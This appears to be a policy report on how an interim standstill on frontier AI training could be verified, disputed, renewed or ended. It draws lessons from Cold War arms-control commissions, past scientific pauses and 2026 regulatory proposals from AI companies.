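Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching country detects an unsuccessful attempt. V is what the two countries save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, so it is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the cheat would gain from a successful programme, c is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With λ = 0.1, V = 10, G = 40, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, the deal holds only if τ is at least 22%.

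Inspectors are unnecessary if satellites and spies can show whether a country is keeping the deal. Otherwise, the country has to open up, which makes its compliance easier to check but leaves it weaker if the deal collapses. No deal is possible when the access needed to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but limits on battleships succeeded because spies could check them. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

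In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. Inspectors confirming that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Better technology does not necessarily help, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying reduces access, which leaves more doubt and leads to demands for more access.

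The trade-off is mild for public releases and new buildings, which a rival can watch anyway. It is severe for training, and in one way worse than for missiles, because an inspector who reads training code may learn methods that help a rival laboratory catch up, a risk that counting missiles doesn't carry.

Inspectors can use a power meter to confirm that chips are switched off, without learning anything about anyone's code. They need to know much more about the work to confirm that chips in use are not training. A complete shutdown therefore protects secrets better, but it costs far more in lost business, so few companies would accept it for more than a short time. Restricting the connections between chips is a possible compromise.

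Some doubt will remain, and politicians have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Raising a suspected breach

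If a party sees something suspicious and makes a public accusation, it could end a standstill by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union had the Standing Consultative Commission for such cases. Each country appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could ask for an extra session or write to the other between sessions.

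The meetings were private. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, said in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders concluded that one of them had broken the agreement. The US government still told congressional committees about any understandings that resulted.

In *SALT Compliance*, the White House aide Connor (1976) passed on a Pentagon paper describing how Washington checked its own evidence before it complained. Intelligence analysts sent their findings to a working group, which decided whether there was a compliance question, and the president decided whether to raise it.

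The commission settled a dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 forbade the two countries to test air-defence equipment against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence detected signals like those of the SA-5's radar during Soviet missile tests. The United States raised the matter in February 1975 without revealing its sources. That spring the Soviet side replied that it had used the radar only as a measuring instrument, which the treaty allowed. By then the signals had stopped. In April the Americans said they assumed both sides now agreed that such use would be inconsistent with the treaty, and closed the matter.

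The Soviet side could stop without admitting anything, and the United States got what it wanted within about two months of complaining. But the United States had taken more than a year to become confident enough to complain, which would be too slow for a 90-day standstill. Daley makes the same point about AI, arguing that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning".

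In 1976, the United States responded proportionately when the Soviet Union fell behind on an obligation under SALT I. The agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers on land. The Soviet Union was late dismantling 41 of these launchers, admitted this before the United States complained, and promised to finish by 1 June. The United States demanded that no more submarines carrying the replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. This withheld only the benefit the Soviet Union had not yet earned and left the rest of the agreement in place. The Soviet Union met both the deadline and the demand.

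The commission could not settle the dispute over a large radar that American satellites found in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards, because one further inland could help to direct missile defences. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of seven violations in a report to Congress, and Moscow responded by complaining publicly about American conduct. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought at the time that negotiation could still resolve the disputes. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations of cheating made it harder for the commission to discuss them usefully.

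The United States told its delegation to the treaty's 1988 review to seek the radar's dismantling but not to negotiate about unresolved disputes, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

The publicity probably made it harder for Moscow to back down, but Moscow also had much more to lose by giving up the radar than by stopping the SA-5 tests. A private commission can clear up mistakes and let a party quietly drop something it can do without, but it has little power over a party that has decided to keep what it built.

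The parties to an AI standstill could follow the same steps, only faster:

1. **Complain privately.** Describe the conduct without saying how you know about it, and ask a question that records can answer, such as whether any site used more than 30,000 chips on one job in a given week. Ask the other side to pause that job while it replies. Under the complaints clause drafted earlier, 12 days could pass before the injured side may resume its own work. If it noticed a 30-day run on day 10, the run would be almost three-quarters finished by then.
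2. **Ask for an explanation with evidence.** The logs for that week may be enough. If they are too sensitive to send, an inspector whom both sides accept could read them on site.
3. **Correct the breach.** The developer stops the run and deletes the weights, or locks them away under both sides' control, so that it gains nothing from having started.
4. **Answer in proportion.** If the developer keeps the model, the other side may do the same amount of training, and then both stop again. After 10 days on 100,000 chips, that would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

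## Renewing, replacing or ending a standstill

An interim standstill is supposed to end, so the parties should decide how before it begins. They can set a date, name a condition that lifts the standstill, let either side leave after giving notice, or hold back until they reach a fuller agreement. They can also leave the ending unspecified.

A fixed end date is the simplest option because nobody can dispute whether it has passed. But it encourages cheating just beforehand, and a developer can spend the final weeks preparing a training run to start the next day. A condition, such as passing a safety test, ties the end of the standstill to the reason for it, but someone has to judge whether the developers have met it. Allowing withdrawal after notice protects a party whose circumstances change and gives the other side time to react. A standstill can also last until the parties reach a fuller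 agreement, which keeps it in force while they negotiate. However, a party that likes the standstill then has little reason to finish the talks, and one that wants to leave can declare that they have failed. If the parties don't specify how the standstill ends, either can gradually stop complying without saying so, as China seems to have done with the cyber-theft pledge.

The 90-day draft above combines an end date with 21 days' notice. It would be better with a meeting about three weeks before the last day to decide on renewal, because parties that expect to renew have less reason to cheat near the end.

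### Seven exit conditions compared

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper, examines when countries should relax a limit on training compute. It assumes that China and NATO members have agreed to the limit and that none can switch off another's chips. Finke uses four criteria to rate seven conditions for relaxing the limit. Accuracy is how well a condition shows that the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves each country and how well similar conditions have worked before.

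| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
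| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The high verifiability rating for "no incidents" also seems generous, since Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm, and that someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an incident on purpose.

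Finke gives accuracy the most weight. Only preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to withstand harm, scores high on accuracy, but preparedness is hard to turn into a test. Finke cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that ended on the first result would have ended too early.

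Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on the conditions in that time, they may extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the members could respond if an outsider began building one.

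A 90-day standstill is too short for a new organisation, but the reasoning about notice still applies. Each side should give at least as much notice as the other needs to restart, which may be only weeks for companies that already have their chips. The parties should also write down what happens if they fail to agree on renewal. If the standstill lapses without an agreement, a party that would rather race can end it by refusing every proposal.

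If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. The example is weak support, since Japan ended that treaty by giving notice, as its terms allowed.

### Arms limits without a treaty in force

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limits in SALT I, their 1972 freeze on missile launchers, for more than eight years after it expired on 3 October 1977. They were still negotiating its successor, so each issued a statement in late September. The United States said it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement if the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and the Soviet government promised the same. Because neither statement was binding, the Carter administration argued that it didn't need Congress to approve an extension.

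President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over a SALT II limit. The treaty would have expired that December even if the Senate had approved it.

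Self-interest kept the limits in place. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union had active missile factories that could have expanded its forces quickly. But the arrangement worked better as a freeze than as a reduction. The Soviet Union did not remove all of the roughly 250 launchers and bombers that SALT II would have required it to cut, because the treaty never took effect.

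Reagan increasingly argued that the Soviet Union was violating the agreements, for example by testing a forbidden new missile and encrypting the test data. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. It exceeded a SALT II limit on 28 November, when the air force fielded its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles. The Soviet government said it would stay within the limits for the time being. Under the informal arrangement, it had six months' warning only because Reagan chose to announce his decision that early.

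New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two countries did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the limits.

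On 22 September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Trump said in October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Washington sent no formal acceptance. In January 2026, Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." Russia's foreign ministry announced on 4 February that it considered both countries free of their obligations. The next day, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. He had long wanted China included in any new deal, and China had refused.

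American press reports described talks about observing the old limits for at least six more months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension was hard to imagine. Yet on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, though the United States had not made a matching promise.

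Both countries stayed within the treaty's limits after it ended because neither could build up quickly and each could expect the other to respond. But both have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Without inspections or shared data, they can still use satellites to count each other's silos and submarines, but can't easily tell how many warheads are inside. The SALT limits survived partly because they covered launchers, which satellites can see. An AI standstill that continued after its written agreement ended would have the same advantage if it limited new data centres, but not if it limited training.

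### How temporary halts became rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, though they still advised against the most dangerous ones.

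The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. In the 16 months between the Asilomar meeting and the guidelines, laboratories had the meeting's recommendations to follow. The scientists had asked for both the meeting and official guidance in their original letter, so the pause came with a plan for replacing it.

The pause on H5N1 bird flu research lasted much longer than its organisers had planned. Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss its benefits and risks. That discussion took longer than 60 days, so they extended the pause, ending it on 23 January 2013. Even then, they said that work should resume only in countries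 that had decided on the conditions for it. The US government published its funding rules the following month.

Under the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and stopped installing centrifuges, while the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China eased some sanctions. The deal was to run for six months from 20 January 2014, and the parties could renew it by consent. They renewed it several times before reaching the fuller agreement of July 2015, and kept the interim measures in place until that agreement took effect in January 2016.

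Iran received its frozen oil money in instalments, and international inspectors reported regularly on what it had done, so both sides had something to lose each month. But a fuller agreement isn't necessarily more durable. The 2015 agreement was also a political commitment, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

All these halts depended on very few participants. Only a small number of laboratories could do the DNA experiments in 1974, and the 39 flu researchers included the leaders of the main teams. Seven states made the Iran deal, and only one of them had to stop nuclear work. Few companies can train frontier AI models, which also makes a standstill easier. But an AI company that holds back risks losing customers, while the biologists mostly risked delayed publications. Public funders could also withhold the biologists' grants, whereas AI companies have their own money.

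### The proposals of 30 November 2026

The companies that want to replace voluntary restraint on AI with firmer limits disagree about who should impose them. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants Congress to do so. His five principles for regulation would apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
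2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test and audit the models. The government can block training, internal use or release after a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators check each company's safety practices.
4. A company waits, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency can lengthen the wait.
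5. The government can stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a given capability without matching safety and security.

According to UA.News, Amodei considers limiting the compute used to improve AI as another way to achieve the fifth aim, but he prefers capability thresholds. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and following the federal law would not protect a company from negligence lawsuits.

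The waiting period, meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, is closest to a standstill. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates its effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

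*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates depend on one group's assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei hoped in September to gain an extra year or two, so he would need much more than this measure.

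Some critics therefore want Congress to go further. Lifland favours limits on the compute used for AI research and an immediate pause while the United States seeks a deal with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor what its model is doing. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

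**perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]**

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If it always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. At one in four, it would be 4, so lower perplexity is better.

A limit on perplexity would be easier to state because it is a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. They would need to use the same test text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone, like a limit on pretraining, could therefore miss some of this progress.

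OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards. That is a good reason for common rules. But Altman calls the proposal for them a "high-level idea", and UA.News notes that it doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, each company would be relying on the others' promises, much as now.

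### Would the rules favour large firms?

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because he says small firms can't absorb its costs. He also objects to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier. He says in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that this threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models.

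He makes a good point about the threshold. At the chip speed and utilisation used earlier, a 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $1.4 billion. A $1 million audit would add 7% to the start-up's training bill but less than 0.1% to the large laboratory's. As chips get cheaper, more companies would cross a fixed threshold.

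This is mainly an argument for a higher threshold. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California's SB 53 already spares most small developers by adding a revenue test. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason for some rules on smaller models, but not necessarily for the same audits and waiting periods.

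Sacks also expects models to wait in line for testing while China catches up, an objection that a higher threshold would not answer. In August he compared a proposed testing body to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Deadlines for the tests would reduce the risk of delay, but only if the agency had enough staff to meet them. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

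The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public. That is only partly reassuring, because agencies would set much of the detail later, in rules that few people read. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want a new agency that promotes competition and enforces safety tests. They also note that officials lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations, which are hard for outsiders to check and can benefit companies with good access to the White House even without a statute.

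The waiting period itself would mostly burden the leading AI developers, because it delays their use of their own best models. A start-up that only builds products on existing models would lose little.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill. Companies may therefore have to decide whether to continue their voluntary measures long before any law takes effect.

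### Signs that a standstill is about to end

No single sign is conclusive, but several together should make the other party ask questions and prepare to restart.

- A party weakens its wording, for example by promising only to give notice. This can be a false alarm, since the American pause in nuclear testing held for 20 months after Eisenhower did so.
- It stops sharing information. Russia did this in 2023 and still said it would keep to the New START numbers, so the loss of data may only make a breach harder to see.
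- It makes preparations that the permitted work doesn't need. In AI these could include leaving large numbers of chips idle, or moving staff from safety work back to pretraining. This is stronger evidence than words because it costs money.
- It stops complaining in private and starts accusing the other side in public, as Reagan did before abandoning the SALT limits.
- An outsider moves ahead. During Anthropic's delay, Google released a model that it says ranks first on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker.
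- The end date is close and nobody has arranged a meeting about renewal.

Anthropic's delay will be an early test case in January. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", Tech Trenches reports. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but that number doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain. If Anthropic starts training without publishing what improved, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met its own standard or gave in to competition.
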